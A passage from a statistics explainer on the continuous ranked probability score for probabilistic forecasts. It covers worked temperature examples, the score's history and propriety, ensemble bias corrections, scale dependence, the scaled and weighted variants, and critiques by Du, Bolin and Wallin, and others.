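where $F$ is the forecast's CDF and $y$ is the outcome. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ stands for a step function that is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. This step is the CDF of a forecast that gave probability 1 to what happened, so the score measures how far a forecast's CDF was from that of a perfect forecast.

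Suppose a forecaster gives noon temperatures of 14, 15 and 18 °C a chance of one third each, and the thermometer reads 16 °C. The CRPS takes four steps:

1. Draw the forecast's CDF. It is 0 below 14 °C, rises by a third at each of the three values, and is 1 from 18 °C upwards.
2. Draw the step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 16 °C.
3. Square the gap between the two at every temperature.
4. Add up the area under the squared gap.

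| Temperatures | Forecast's CDF | Step | Squared gap | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 15 °C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1 °C | 0.111 |
| 15 to 16 °C | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 °C | 0.444 |
| 16 to 18 °C | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 2 °C | 0.222 |

The CRPS is the total, 0.778 °C. The two curves coincide below 14 °C and above 18 °C, so those temperatures add nothing.

*A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), from the European weather-forecasting centre ECMWF, describes the CRPS as the area between the two curves, which is a useful picture but leaves out the squaring. The area without squaring in this example is 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.667 °C, the average distance between the forecast's values and the outcome. A score equal to that area would be improper, because a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median.

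### A yes-or-no question at every threshold

At any threshold, the squared gap between the two distribution functions equals the Brier score for predicting whether the temperature will be at or below that threshold. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score integrated over all possible thresholds. For example, the forecaster gave a probability of 2/3 that the temperature would be at or below 15.5 °C. It was higher, so both the Brier score and the squared gap at 15.5 °C are (2/3)² = 0.444.

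The idea began with forecasts of ordered categories. Suppose a day can be cold, mild or hot, and it turns out hot. One forecaster was certain of cold and another was certain of mild. Both get an infinite log score. If an evaluator applies the Brier score to each category and adds the results, both get 2. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the Python library scoringrules, uses a similar example to show how to separate them. The evaluator instead applies the Brier score to cumulative probabilities, asking whether the day will be cold and whether it will be mild or colder. The forecaster who said "cold" was wrong on both questions and scores 2. The one who said "mild" was wrong only on the second and scores 1.

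This is the ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein published in 1969. Allan Murphy analysed it the same year and compared it with the Brier score in 1970. Also in 1970, Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein published a family of strictly proper scores that are sensitive to distance.

*The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1973) extended the idea to continuous quantities. Matheson and Winkler objected that the log score and similar rules ignore probability near the outcome. In their procedure, a forecaster states a whole CDF, and an experimenter picks a threshold and scores the CDF's value there as a yes-or-no forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold should report honestly at all of them. But the score would depend heavily on which threshold the experimenter picked, so they integrated it over all thresholds. Integrating the Brier score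 this way gives the CRPS.

Matheson and Winkler also let the experimenter weight some thresholds more than others, for example to emphasise high temperatures. While finishing the report, they learned that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule in a different way. Later authors usually cite the journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1976).

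Gneiting and Raftery attribute the slow adoption of the CRPS to a lack of explicit formulas, which led researchers in 1977 and 1985 to propose numerical integration. Atmospheric scientists took a new interest in the score from about 2000.

### Two other ways to calculate it

*Quantile loss.* If a forecaster reports $q$ as the quantile at level $\alpha$, the quantile loss is $\alpha(y - q)$ if the outcome is above $q$, and $(1-\alpha)(q - y)$ if it is below. At the 90% level, each degree by which the outcome exceeds the quantile costs nine times as much as a degree in the other direction. The CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels:

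$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \left(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q_\alpha\} - \alpha\right)(q_\alpha - y)\, d\alpha,$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$. In the three-value example, the quantile is 14 °C for levels up to 1/3, 15 °C for levels up to 2/3, and 18 °C above that. The average loss is 0.389 °C, half of 0.778. (One formula in scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* omits the factor of 2, although the version for samples on the same page includes it.)

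Matheson and Winkler also came close to this form with a second family of scores, based on the "newsboy problem", in which a seller has to order newspapers before knowing the demand. Unsold papers and missed sales have different costs, and the best order is a quantile of the demand. Matheson and Winkler integrated the seller's payoff over all quantile levels. The resulting family overlaps with the one that uses thresholds, although they considered the two completely different. With equal weight on every quantile level, the newsboy score ranks forecasts exactly as the CRPS does.

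*Error minus half the spread.* Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. In the example, the distances to 16 °C are 2, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.667. The nine possible pairs of draws, including each value with itself, have an average distance of 1.778. Half of that is 0.889, so the CRPS is 1.667 − 0.889 = 0.778.

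To see why this works, count the thresholds that separate two numbers. The distance between $X$ and $y$ is the total width of the thresholds that have one of them on each side. If $x$ is below $y$, it separates them with probability $F(x)$; if $x$ is above $y$, it separates them with probability $1 - F(x)$. Two draws from the forecast fall on opposite sides of $x$ with probability $2F(x)(1 - F(x))$. Subtracting half of this leaves

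$$F - F(1-F) = F^2 \;\text{ below } y, \qquad (1-F) - F(1-F) = (1-F)^2 \;\text{ above } y,$$

which is the squared gap in the definition.

Widening a forecast increases its average distance to the outcome. This counters the incentive to exaggerate uncertainty that the minus sign may seem to create, a worry ECMWF also raises. For a Gaussian centred exactly on the outcome, each extra degree of standard deviation adds 0.80 °C to the first term and subtracts only 0.56 °C through the second.

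### Single-number forecasts and units

If a forecaster puts all the probability on one value $m$, the forecast's CDF is a step at $m$. The gap is 1 between $m$ and $y$ and 0 everywhere else, so the CRPS is $|m - y|$, the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore compare single-number forecasts and full distributions on the same scale. The log score doesn't allow this comparison, because a single-number forecast has no density.

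Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, using nearly three million forecasts of upper-air temperature three days ahead, from around the world. ECMWF's high-resolution model, which gives one number per case, had an average CRPS of 0.998 °C. The researchers then used past forecasts and outcomes to turn each number into a distribution, which lowered the score by about a quarter, to 0.736 °C, without any further runs of the weather model. A set of 51 model runs, which needs much more computation, scored 0.696 °C.

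CDF values have no units, so the CRPS has the units of the outcome. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score by 1.8. A forecast scores zero only if it puts all its probability on the outcome. A statement such as "20% lower CRPS" is therefore meaningful and holds in either unit, unlike the same statement about the NLPD. A drawback of this dependence on scale is that cases with large uncertainty count for more in the average (Bolin and Wallin, 2019, *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*).

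### Why the CRPS is strictly proper

Suppose outcomes follow a distribution with CDF $G$, and a forecaster reports $F$. At a threshold $x$, the outcome is at or below $x$ with probability $G(x)$. The expected Brier score there is

$$G(1-F)^2 + (1-G)F^2 = (F-G)^2 + G(1-G).$$

Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS:

$$S(F, G) = \int (F-G)^2\, dx + \int G(1-G)\, dx.$$

The second integral doesn't depend on the forecast, and it is the expected score of someone who reports $G$. The first integral is therefore the penalty for reporting anything else. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if $F$ and $G$ are equal everywhere. (They can't differ at just one point, because a CDF is continuous from the right, so any difference would extend over a short interval.)

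Matheson and Winkler interpreted the two parts as a reward for honesty and a reward for expertise. The second integral equals half the average distance between two independent outcomes. For the noon temperature, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, this integral is 0.564 °C, the best expected score for anyone who knows only the distribution.

The argument requires $G$ to have a finite mean, since otherwise the second integral is infinite, as with the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Every forecast then has an infinite expected score, so forecasting $G$ itself only ties with the alternatives. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the CRPS as proper for all distributions and strictly proper for those with a finite mean.

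The proof doesn't use a density, so it holds for rounded temperatures and for rainfall that is exactly zero on many days, without needing a list of special values or added noise. Gneiting and Raftery give rainfall as a reason to define scores directly in terms of the CDF.

### The formula for Gaussian forecasts

For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, let $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$. Then

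$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\left(2\Phi(z) - 1\right) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and CDF of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first two terms in the bracket come from the average distance to the outcome. The last comes from the spread: the difference between two draws is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so its average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and the CRPS subtracts half of that.

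For a forecast with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 1 °C, an outcome of 16.2 °C has $z = 1.2$ and scores 0.748 °C. Here is how the CRPS and the log score of this forecast change with the size of the miss:

| Distance from the mean | Log score (nats) | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 1 °C | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 3 °C | 5.42 | 2.44 |
| 10 °C | 50.9 | 9.44 |
| 60 °C | 1,800.9 | 59.44 |

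An outcome at the mean still scores 0.23 °C because the forecast also gave probability to other temperatures. For large misses, the CRPS is very nearly the distance between the outcome and the mean, minus $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so each further degree of error adds about one degree to the score, while the log score grows with the square of the distance.

### Density spikes

The forecaster who gamed the NLPD put 10% of the probability into spikes at 61 recordable temperatures, which lowered the score from 1.42 nats to −7.4. The same spikes make the expected CRPS slightly worse, raising it from 0.564 °C for the honest forecast to 0.565 °C.

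The CDF integrates the density, which removes the spikes' advantage. Each spike holds a probability of 0.00164, so the CDF rises by 0.00164 across it, however tall it is. Making the spike a thousand times narrower only makes this small rise steeper. The gamed CDF never differs from the honest one by more than 0.02, and the difference worsens its score because the forecaster moved probability from common temperatures to rare ones. Gneiting and Raftery note that the problem from the PASCAL challenge disappears when scores use CDFs.

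A forecaster who knew how the station rounds could put all the probability on the recordable values, in the correct proportions. This would still improve on the smooth bell curve's CRPS, but only by about 0.0002 °C.

The CRPS also ranks a near-perfect forecast above the gamed forecast, whereas the NLPD ranks it below. A forecaster who foresaw every recorded value and issued a Gaussian centred on it with a standard deviation of 0.001 °C has a CRPS of 0.0002 °C, against 0.565 °C for the gamed forecast.

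### The bad record

P states the correct standard deviation of 1 °C and Q states 2 °C, and one record in 1,000 is wrong by 60 °C. Q won on NLPD by a full nat. The CRPS reverses the order:

| | P (states 1 °C) | Q (states 2 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS on the 999 ordinary days | 0.564 | 0.656 |
| CRPS on the bad day | 59.44 | 58.87 |
| Average over all 1,000 days | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Both forecasters get large, almost equal penalties on the bad day. For a far miss, the score is the distance minus $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The distance is 60 °C for both, so Q's only advantage is the 0.56 °C from its wider spread. That advantage would be the same if the record were wrong by 600 °C. P gains 0.092 °C on each ordinary day, so it makes up the loss in about six ordinary days, compared with about 4,240 under the NLPD. Q would need roughly one bad record in seven to score better overall.

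The linear growth limits the effect of the bad record but doesn't remove it. The record raises both averages by about 0.06 °C, and a larger mistake would raise them further because the CRPS has no upper limit.

### The car repair

Forecasts A and B, which tied on the log score for the 10-day repair, differed only in where they put 80% of the probability: on 10.5 to 11.5 days for A and on 100 to 101 days for B. Their CRPS values are 0.58 and 57.86 days:

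| Part of the range | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 to 10 days | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 to 10.5 days | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| The gap before the 80% | 0 | 57.280 |
| The day over which the 80% lies | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| Total | 0.577 | 57.857 |

The whole difference between the two scores comes from the stretch between 10.5 and 100 days, where B's CDF stays at 0.2 while the step function is already at 1. The squared gap of 0.8² = 0.64 over 89.5 days adds 0.64 × 89.5 = 57.28 to B's CRPS. A's CDF starts rising again at 10.5 days, so it has no such stretch.

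The CRPS therefore penalizes misplaced probability in proportion to its distance from the outcome. If B had put the 80% on 12 to 13 days, the stretch would have been only 1.5 days long and B would have scored 1.54.

### Scoring a forecast that is a sample

Many forecasts are a set of simulated values, which meteorologists call an ensemble. If an ensemble has members $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the evaluator can treat it as a distribution with probability $1/M$ on each member and use the form with the error and the spread:

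$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i - x_j|.$$

This is how the three-value forecast's 0.778 °C was calculated. The double sum has $M^2$ terms, so it is slow to compute for large samples. According to scoringrules, sorting the members first allows equivalent formulas that need only about $M \log M$ operations.

The plain estimator is exact if the members are the forecast. If they are random draws from some underlying distribution that the evaluator wants to judge, the score is too high on average, by

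$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X - X'|}{2M}.$$

The excess arises because the double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so the formula underestimates the spread and subtracts too little. When the underlying distribution is correct, the excess is exactly $1/M$ of the true expected score. For the noon temperature, five draws from the correct distribution score 0.677 °C on average instead of 0.564, which is 20% too high. Fifty draws score 0.575, or 2% too high. If two weather centres have equally good models, the one with more ensemble members will therefore tend to get the better score.

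The bias also rewards overconfidence, because it grows with the ensemble's spread. In *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, Ferro calculated which spread gives the best expected score when the members and the outcome are Gaussian with the same mean. The best standard deviation is only 0.38 of the true one with two members, 0.63 with four, and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 with fifty.

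The correction is to average only over pairs of different members, which means replacing $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$ in the plain estimator.

Ferro calls a score fair if ensembles drawn from the true distribution get the best expected score, and this version is fair for independent draws. He applied both versions to seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, the French weather service. The correction lowered ECMWF's score from 51 to 49 mm per month and Météo-France's from 42 to 39. Météo-France still had the lower score, and the corrections were smaller than the standard errors.

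Fairness holds only on average, and single fair scores can look odd. With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, even if the members are 5 and 25 °C. An evaluator needs many cases before the average is informative. With only one member, no useful fair score exists, because one draw contains no information about the spread.

The right version depends on what the members represent. If a forecaster can choose the values freely, the best five under the plain score are the quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For the noon temperature, these have an expected score of 0.578 °C, much better than five random draws and only slightly worse than the full bell curve. The plain score is appropriate here, and also when users will base decisions directly on the listed values. The scoringrules library uses it by default for that reason. Ferro replies that forecasters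 usually intend an ensemble as a sample, which favours the fair version. If the members depend on each other, the correction has to match the form of dependence, and Ferro shows that some forms have no useful fair score.

An evaluator has to smooth the sample before computing the log score, usually by replacing each value with a narrow bell curve, and the score depends on the width of the curves. For the three-value forecast and an outcome of 16 °C, Gaussian curves with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C give a log score of 12.9 nats, while curves with a standard deviation of 1 °C give 2.1 nats. Smoothing would change the CRPS much less, from 0.78 °C without smoothing to 0.74 °C with the narrow curves and 0.61 °C with the wide ones.

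Choosing the width that gives the best log score on past data can bring the spikes back. Walz and colleagues had 5,114 past temperatures at one location, but only 76 distinct values. They warn that when values repeat like this, the width with the best log score may shrink to zero, even when the evaluator leaves out each case in turn. To prevent this, they removed every copy of a value from the forecast before scoring that value.

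## What does the CRPS get wrong?

Because the CRPS has the units of the outcome, it penalizes mistakes more where the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose a forecaster gets the mean of a Gaussian right but states twice the true standard deviation σ. The penalty per case is 0.318 nats under the log score, whatever σ is, but 0.092σ under the CRPS, which is 0.009 when σ is 0.1 and 9.2 when σ is 100. If half the cases in a test set have σ = 0.1 and half have σ = 100, the forecaster's skill on the more predictable half hardly affects the average CRPS.

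### Uncertain cases dominate the average

Bolin and Wallin illustrate the problem with two Gaussian quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. Suppose these are the noon temperatures, in °C, in a cave and on the hillside above it. Forecaster C states three times the true standard deviation for the cave and the correct one for the hillside. Forecaster D states the correct standard deviation for the cave and 1.5 °C instead of 1 °C for the hillside. C's error is larger relative to the true standard deviation, and the log score penalizes C by 0.654 nats and D by only 0.128. Under the CRPS, the penalty is 0.027 °C for C and 0.028 °C for D, so C scores slightly better.

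Bolin and Wallin call a proper score locally scale invariant if it avoids this. Suppose the truth has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a forecast of the same shape has mean μ + *a*σ and standard deviation (1 + *b*)σ, where *a* and *b* are small. The score is locally scale invariant if the resulting penalty doesn't depend on μ or σ, apart from terms that become negligible as *a* and *b* shrink. For Gaussians the penalties are approximately

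$$\text{log score: } \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + b^2, \qquad \text{CRPS: } \sigma\left(0.282\,a^2 + 0.141\,b^2\right).$$

The log score passes and the CRPS fails because of the factor σ. (The formulas also weight errors differently. The CRPS penalizes a small error in the mean twice as much as an equal error in the width, while the log score penalizes it half as much.) Bolin and Wallin don't require the score itself to be independent of scale, since such a score would have to ignore sharpness.

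The effect is large in real data. Bolin and Wallin fitted a model to daily counts of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Removing the 20 or so segments with the highest predicted counts, fewer than a tenth of the total, cut the average CRPS in half.

Scale dependence can also make the evaluator choose the wrong model. In one simulation, Bolin and Wallin generated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, and compared the correct model with models whose standard deviation was slightly wrong. The CRPS ranked the correct model first considerably less often than the log score did. Both scores are proper, so with enough data both would rank it first every time, but scale dependence means the CRPS needs more data to do so.

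Evaluators sometimes want scale dependence. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. A locally scale invariant score would remove the weighting by population, so each person in a small county would count for more than each person in a large one.

### The scaled CRPS

A common way to even out the cases is to divide a forecaster's score by that of a reference method, but the result is generally improper. Bolin and Wallin instead divide by the forecast's own spread and add a term that stops forecasters from inflating it. With lower scores better, their scaled CRPS is

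$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. An evaluator can compute it from a sample as easily as the CRPS.

To see why it is proper, let $D_F$ be the average distance between two draws from the forecast and $D_G$ the same for the truth. The true distribution has the best expected CRPS, so the average distance between a forecast draw and an outcome is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(D_F + D_G)$. The expected scaled CRPS is therefore at least

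$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{D_G}{2D_F} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln D_F.$$

This expression is smallest when $D_F = D_G$, where it equals the honest forecaster's expected score.

Doubling a correct σ worsens the scaled CRPS by 0.137 at any scale. In the cave example, the penalty is 0.295 for C and 0.053 for D, which restores the order given by the log score. The scaled CRPS also did about as well as the log score in the volatility simulation.

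Unlike the CRPS, the scaled CRPS can't score a single-number forecast, because such a forecast has no spread. It also can't score an ensemble whose members all agree, as when every run of a weather model predicts zero rain. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread inside the logarithm, with a matching change to the rest of the formula, but they leave open how to choose the constant. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) object in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the scaled CRPS has no straightforward interpretation.

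Dividing by the spread also restores some of the sensitivity to bad records. In the earlier example, forecasters P and Q stated standard deviations of 1 and 2 °C when 1 °C was correct, and one record was wrong by 60 °C. To make up for that record, P would need about six ordinary days under the CRPS, 191 under the scaled CRPS and about 4,240 under the NLPD.

An evaluator more concerned about outliers can use Bolin and Wallin's robust CRPS, which treats any distance above a chosen limit as equal to the limit. It remains proper, unlike a log score that is capped after it is computed. When they added one outlier to simulated spatial data, the robust versions of the CRPS and scaled CRPS led to fewer wrong choices between models. But a fixed limit also restricts the penalties where σ really is large, so neither robust version is locally scale invariant.

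### Outcomes between two peaks

Du raises a different objection, that for any forecast the CRPS is lowest when the outcome is the median, even if the forecast gave almost no density to it. The slope of the score with respect to the outcome $y$ is $2F(y) - 1$, which is zero at the median and does not involve the density at $y$.

Take a forecast that gives equal weight to two bell curves, centred at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1:

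| Outcome | Density | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the peaks) | 0.0000015 | 13.4 | 2.22 |
| 5 (on a peak) | 0.199 | 1.6 | 2.62 |

The forecaster gave 0 almost no probability, yet the forecast gets a better CRPS if 0 occurs than if 5 does. Du finds it ironic that the forecast's developer should hope for an outcome that is practically impossible under the forecast.

The natural reply is that a scoring rule is meant to compare different forecasts for the same outcome, whereas the table compares different outcomes for the same forecast. Forecasters may hope for 0, but they can't choose the outcome, so they have no reason to misreport. If outcomes really come from the two peaks, the honest forecast has an expected CRPS of 2.78, while a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a worse one, 3.05. An evaluator could make 5 score better than 0 by adding a function of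 the outcome to everyone's CRPS, and no ranking would change. So the comparison in the table doesn't affect an evaluation.

Du's argument also covers rival forecasts for the same outcome. Du calls a score implausible if, for every ratio above 1, there are two forecasts and an outcome such that one forecast's density at the outcome is higher by that ratio, yet that forecast gets the worse score. For example, suppose the two peaks are moved to 0 and 10, keeping their shape, and the outcome is 0. The shifted forecast gives the outcome about 134,000 times the density that the original does, but its CRPS is worse, at 2.62 against 2.22.

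Both forecasts have the same spread, so their CRPS differs only because of the average distance to the outcome. Draws from the original forecast are about 5 away. Half the draws from the shifted forecast are 0.8 away on average, but the other half are 10 away, so the overall average is 5.4. If the peaks were infinitely narrow, both averages would be 5 and the two forecasts would score the same.

More data wouldn't necessarily help. Du imagines that all outcomes fall at or very near 0 and that a researcher is fitting a two-peaked forecast whose centre is the only adjustable part. Minimizing the CRPS puts the centre at 0, with a peak on either side and almost no density where the outcomes are. Minimizing the log score puts one of the peaks on the outcomes. Propriety doesn't settle the matter because no forecast in the family is correct. (If the researcher could change the shape, a single bell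 curve at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would score 0.23 and beat all of them.)

Du also uses such examples to dispute the claim, made by Kohonen and Suomela among others, that the CRPS rewards high probability near the outcome. The claim needs a qualification. Moving probability towards the outcome from one side, without crossing it, always improves the CRPS, because the forecast's CDF gets closer to the step function at every threshold the probability passes. But such moves alone can't turn either two-peaked forecast into the other, so their ranking depends on how the CRPS weighs one peak near the outcome and one far away against two at moderate distances.

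Whether that trade is sensible depends on the user. Someone who must pick one number, and whose loss is proportional to the error, would pick the median, which is 0 for the original forecast, exactly right, and 5 for the shifted one. A rescue team that can search only one of two valleys would be much better off with the shifted forecast, which gave a 50% chance to the right valley. Du's examples therefore show that the CRPS can be a poor guide when forecasts have several separate peaks and the user needs to know where those peaks are, but they don't show that the CRPS is inconsistent.

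### Rare events cost little

The CRPS squares differences between probabilities, so it hardly penalizes a forecaster for overlooking a rare event. Suppose the noon temperature's departure from its average normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 °C, but on 1% of days a warm mountain wind adds 10 °C. A forecaster who doesn't know about the wind issues the plain bell curve every day. At thresholds between the normal and windy temperatures, this forecaster's CDF is too high by about 0.01, which squares to 0.0001. Integrated over all thresholds, the squared error raises the expected CRPS by 0.0009 °C, or 0.14% of the 0.652 °C that a forecaster who issued the true distribution would score. The same mistake raises the expected log score by 0.44 nats.

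These penalties have different units, but we can compare each with the penalty for a biased mean. Under the CRPS, ignoring the wind is about as bad as being wrong by 0.06 °C every day when there is no wind, and under the log score the equivalent error is about 0.94 °C. If the wind blew half as often, the CRPS penalty would fall to about a quarter of its size, but the log penalty only to about half.

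Scoring only hot days is a mistake, even for an evaluator who cares about those days. If only days more than 5 °C above average counted, the best strategy would be to forecast the warm wind every day. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) point out in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that, in general, multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

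The usual remedy is to put the weight on the thresholds instead, as Matheson and Winkler had allowed:

$$\int w(x)\left[F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right]^2 dx.$$

Setting $w(x)$ to 1 above 5 °C and 0 below it leaves out the thresholds at which ordinary days differ. With this weighting, the forecaster who ignores the wind scores 0.9% worse than the perfect one, up from 0.14% without it. The weighting helps, but the score still squares the small gap in probability.

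The weighted CRPS also has the scale problem. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues consider extreme rainfall in a region where the heaviest storms are much bigger in some places than in others. Accuracy matters equally everywhere because drains and dams are built for local conditions, but the places with the biggest storms dominate the average score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues therefore divide the weighted score by the forecast's own weighted spread, as in the scaled CRPS. With a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below, the result is locally tail-scale invariant, meaning that the invariance holds for distributions restricted to values above a high threshold. The score breaks down when a forecast gives no probability to anything above the threshold, because the weighted spread is then zero. This happens with an ensemble that has no extreme members.

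De Punder and colleagues also point out that, for regions other than a single tail, the weighted CRPS can depend on where a forecast puts its probability outside the region of interest. Suppose the evaluator cares only about temperatures between 10 and 20 °C, and two forecasts agree completely within that range, but one puts the rest of its probability below 10 °C and the other puts it above 20 °C. Their CDFs differ throughout the range, so their weighted CRPS values can differ too. De Punder and colleagues avoid this by merging all outcomes outside the range into one before applying the score. They accept that the extra information the weighted CRPS uses can be valuable in some applications.

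Some statisticians argue that no average score can judge the extreme tail. Mixing a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one barely changes the expected score, even though the heavy tail dominates at extreme enough values. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same mixing can give a forecast any variance, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary values. If a test set has $n$ cases and $n\varepsilon$ is small, the data contain almost no information about the added part, so changing the score can't solve the problem.

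### Fine detail also counts for little

The CRPS is barely affected by density spikes because narrow features hardly change the CDF, so it also gives little credit for narrow features that are real and useful. Suppose a parcel will arrive within the next hour, which is divided into six equally likely ten-minute slots, and the courier always comes in the middle minute of a slot. One forecaster knows this, while another spreads the probability evenly over the hour.

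The informed forecaster assigns ten times as much density to the actual outcome, which improves the log score by 2.30 nats. The expected CRPS improves only from 9.86 to 9.75 minutes, about 1%. The pattern is indeed almost worthless to someone whose loss is proportional to the error in minutes, since the main uncertainty is which slot it will be, but it would be very valuable to someone who can wait at the door for only six minutes of the hour.

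### Changing the measuring scale

Taking the logarithm of the outcome can change which forecaster has the better CRPS. Suppose two forecasters predict that 50 and 160 people will catch a disease, each giving a single number, and 100 people catch it. Their CRPS values are 50 and 60, so the first forecaster scores better. On a logarithmic scale the values are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 1.6 = 0.47, so the second scores better. The NLPD avoids this problem because taking the logarithm changes every forecaster's score by the same amount, which leaves the differences between them the same.

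If an evaluator transforms both the forecast and the outcome by an increasing function φ, a change of variable in the integral gives

$$\int \varphi'(x)\left[F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right]^2 dx.$$

Applying an increasing function φ to both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS gives a weighted CRPS whose weight is the slope of φ. Taking logarithms weights each threshold $x$ by $1/x$, so the thresholds from 10 to 20 cases count as much as those from 1,000 to 2,000. The score remains proper, but it measures error on the transformed scale rather than in the original units.

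Du considers the reversals a serious defect. In one of Du's examples, the ranking of two wind speed forecasts reverses for outcomes between about 11.5 and 11.9 when the evaluator scores the cube of the speed, which determines wind power, instead of the speed itself. The forecasts contain the same information on either scale. But any score that uses distance needs a scale, and an error of 10 cases differs from an error of 10%. An evaluator using the CRPS must therefore decide which scale matters to the user, which is unnecessary with the NLPD.

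Bosse and colleagues argue that epidemiologists should often compute the CRPS on the logarithmic scale. Epidemics grow roughly exponentially, so overestimating the growth rate produces a larger absolute error than underestimating it by the same amount. If 100 weekly cases grow to 272 in two weeks, a forecaster whose weekly growth rate is 0.2 too low predicts 182 cases, and one whose rate is 0.2 too high predicts 406. The errors are 90 and 134 cases, but both are 0.4 on the logarithmic scale.

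To see how much the choice matters, Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of cases and deaths from many teams. They used forecasts from seven models, issued between March 2021 and December 2022, that covered 32 locations and looked one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast had 23 quantiles, which they scored with the weighted interval score, an approximation to the CRPS. They added 1 to every count before taking logarithms because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

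For two-week-ahead forecasts, a tenfold increase in predicted cases went with roughly a 7.5-fold increase in the score on the original scale and a slight decrease on the logarithmic scale. The rankings of models for individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but the rankings based on average scores changed considerably, so changing the scale mainly affected how much each forecast counted in the average. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, came first on both scales.

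On the original scale, forecasts scored worst when they predicted further growth just after an epidemic had peaked. Missing an upswing from low numbers mattered more on the logarithmic scale. On that scale, one model that often overshot moved up in the rankings for cases, and the baseline model moved down because its wide forecasts often included zero.

The logarithm causes problems with small counts. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead of 1 to the counts before taking logarithms, the smallest locations got the most weight. Public-health officials may also have good reason to care most about places with many cases, as Johannes Bracher, one of Bosse's co-authors, and other researchers had argued earlier. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the original and logarithmic scales. *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand*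 used only the logarithmic scale, also after adding 1.

The transformation has to come before the scoring. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes from a lognormal distribution with σ = 1 and took logarithms of the CRPS values after scoring. The forecast with the best score had σ = 0.9, which is narrower than the true distribution, so this score is improper and rewards overconfidence.

### Is the CRPS forgiving of bias?

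Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, conclude that the CRPS is insensitive to location bias, the tendency to guess consistently too high or too low. They analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts from 49 studies, covering 580 quantities whose true values were known. Each forecast gave three values, which the expert thought the quantity had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

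The quantities had different units, so Nane and Cooke didn't apply the ordinary CRPS. They interpolated each expert's CDF and found the level $v = F(y)$ at which the true value fell. If the expert's distributions are right, $v$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They then computed the CRPS of a uniform forecast on that range, with $v$ as the outcome:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} - v + v^2.$$

For each expert, they summed a rescaled version of these scores and calculated how likely such a poor total would be if the expert were well calibrated. They compared this probability with one from the Classical Model, an established method for weighting experts that counts how many true values fall into each of the four ranges between the stated quantiles.

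The CRPS test was more lenient, with an average log probability of −2.76, compared with −3.47 for the Classical Model. Among the 70 experts whose medians were too high exactly as often as too low, the averages were much closer, at −2.50 and −2.68, which supports Nane and Cooke's explanation. The formula gives the same result for $v = 0.4$ and $v = 0.6$, so an expert whose true values always fall at the 40% level does as well as one whose values alternate between 40% and 60%.

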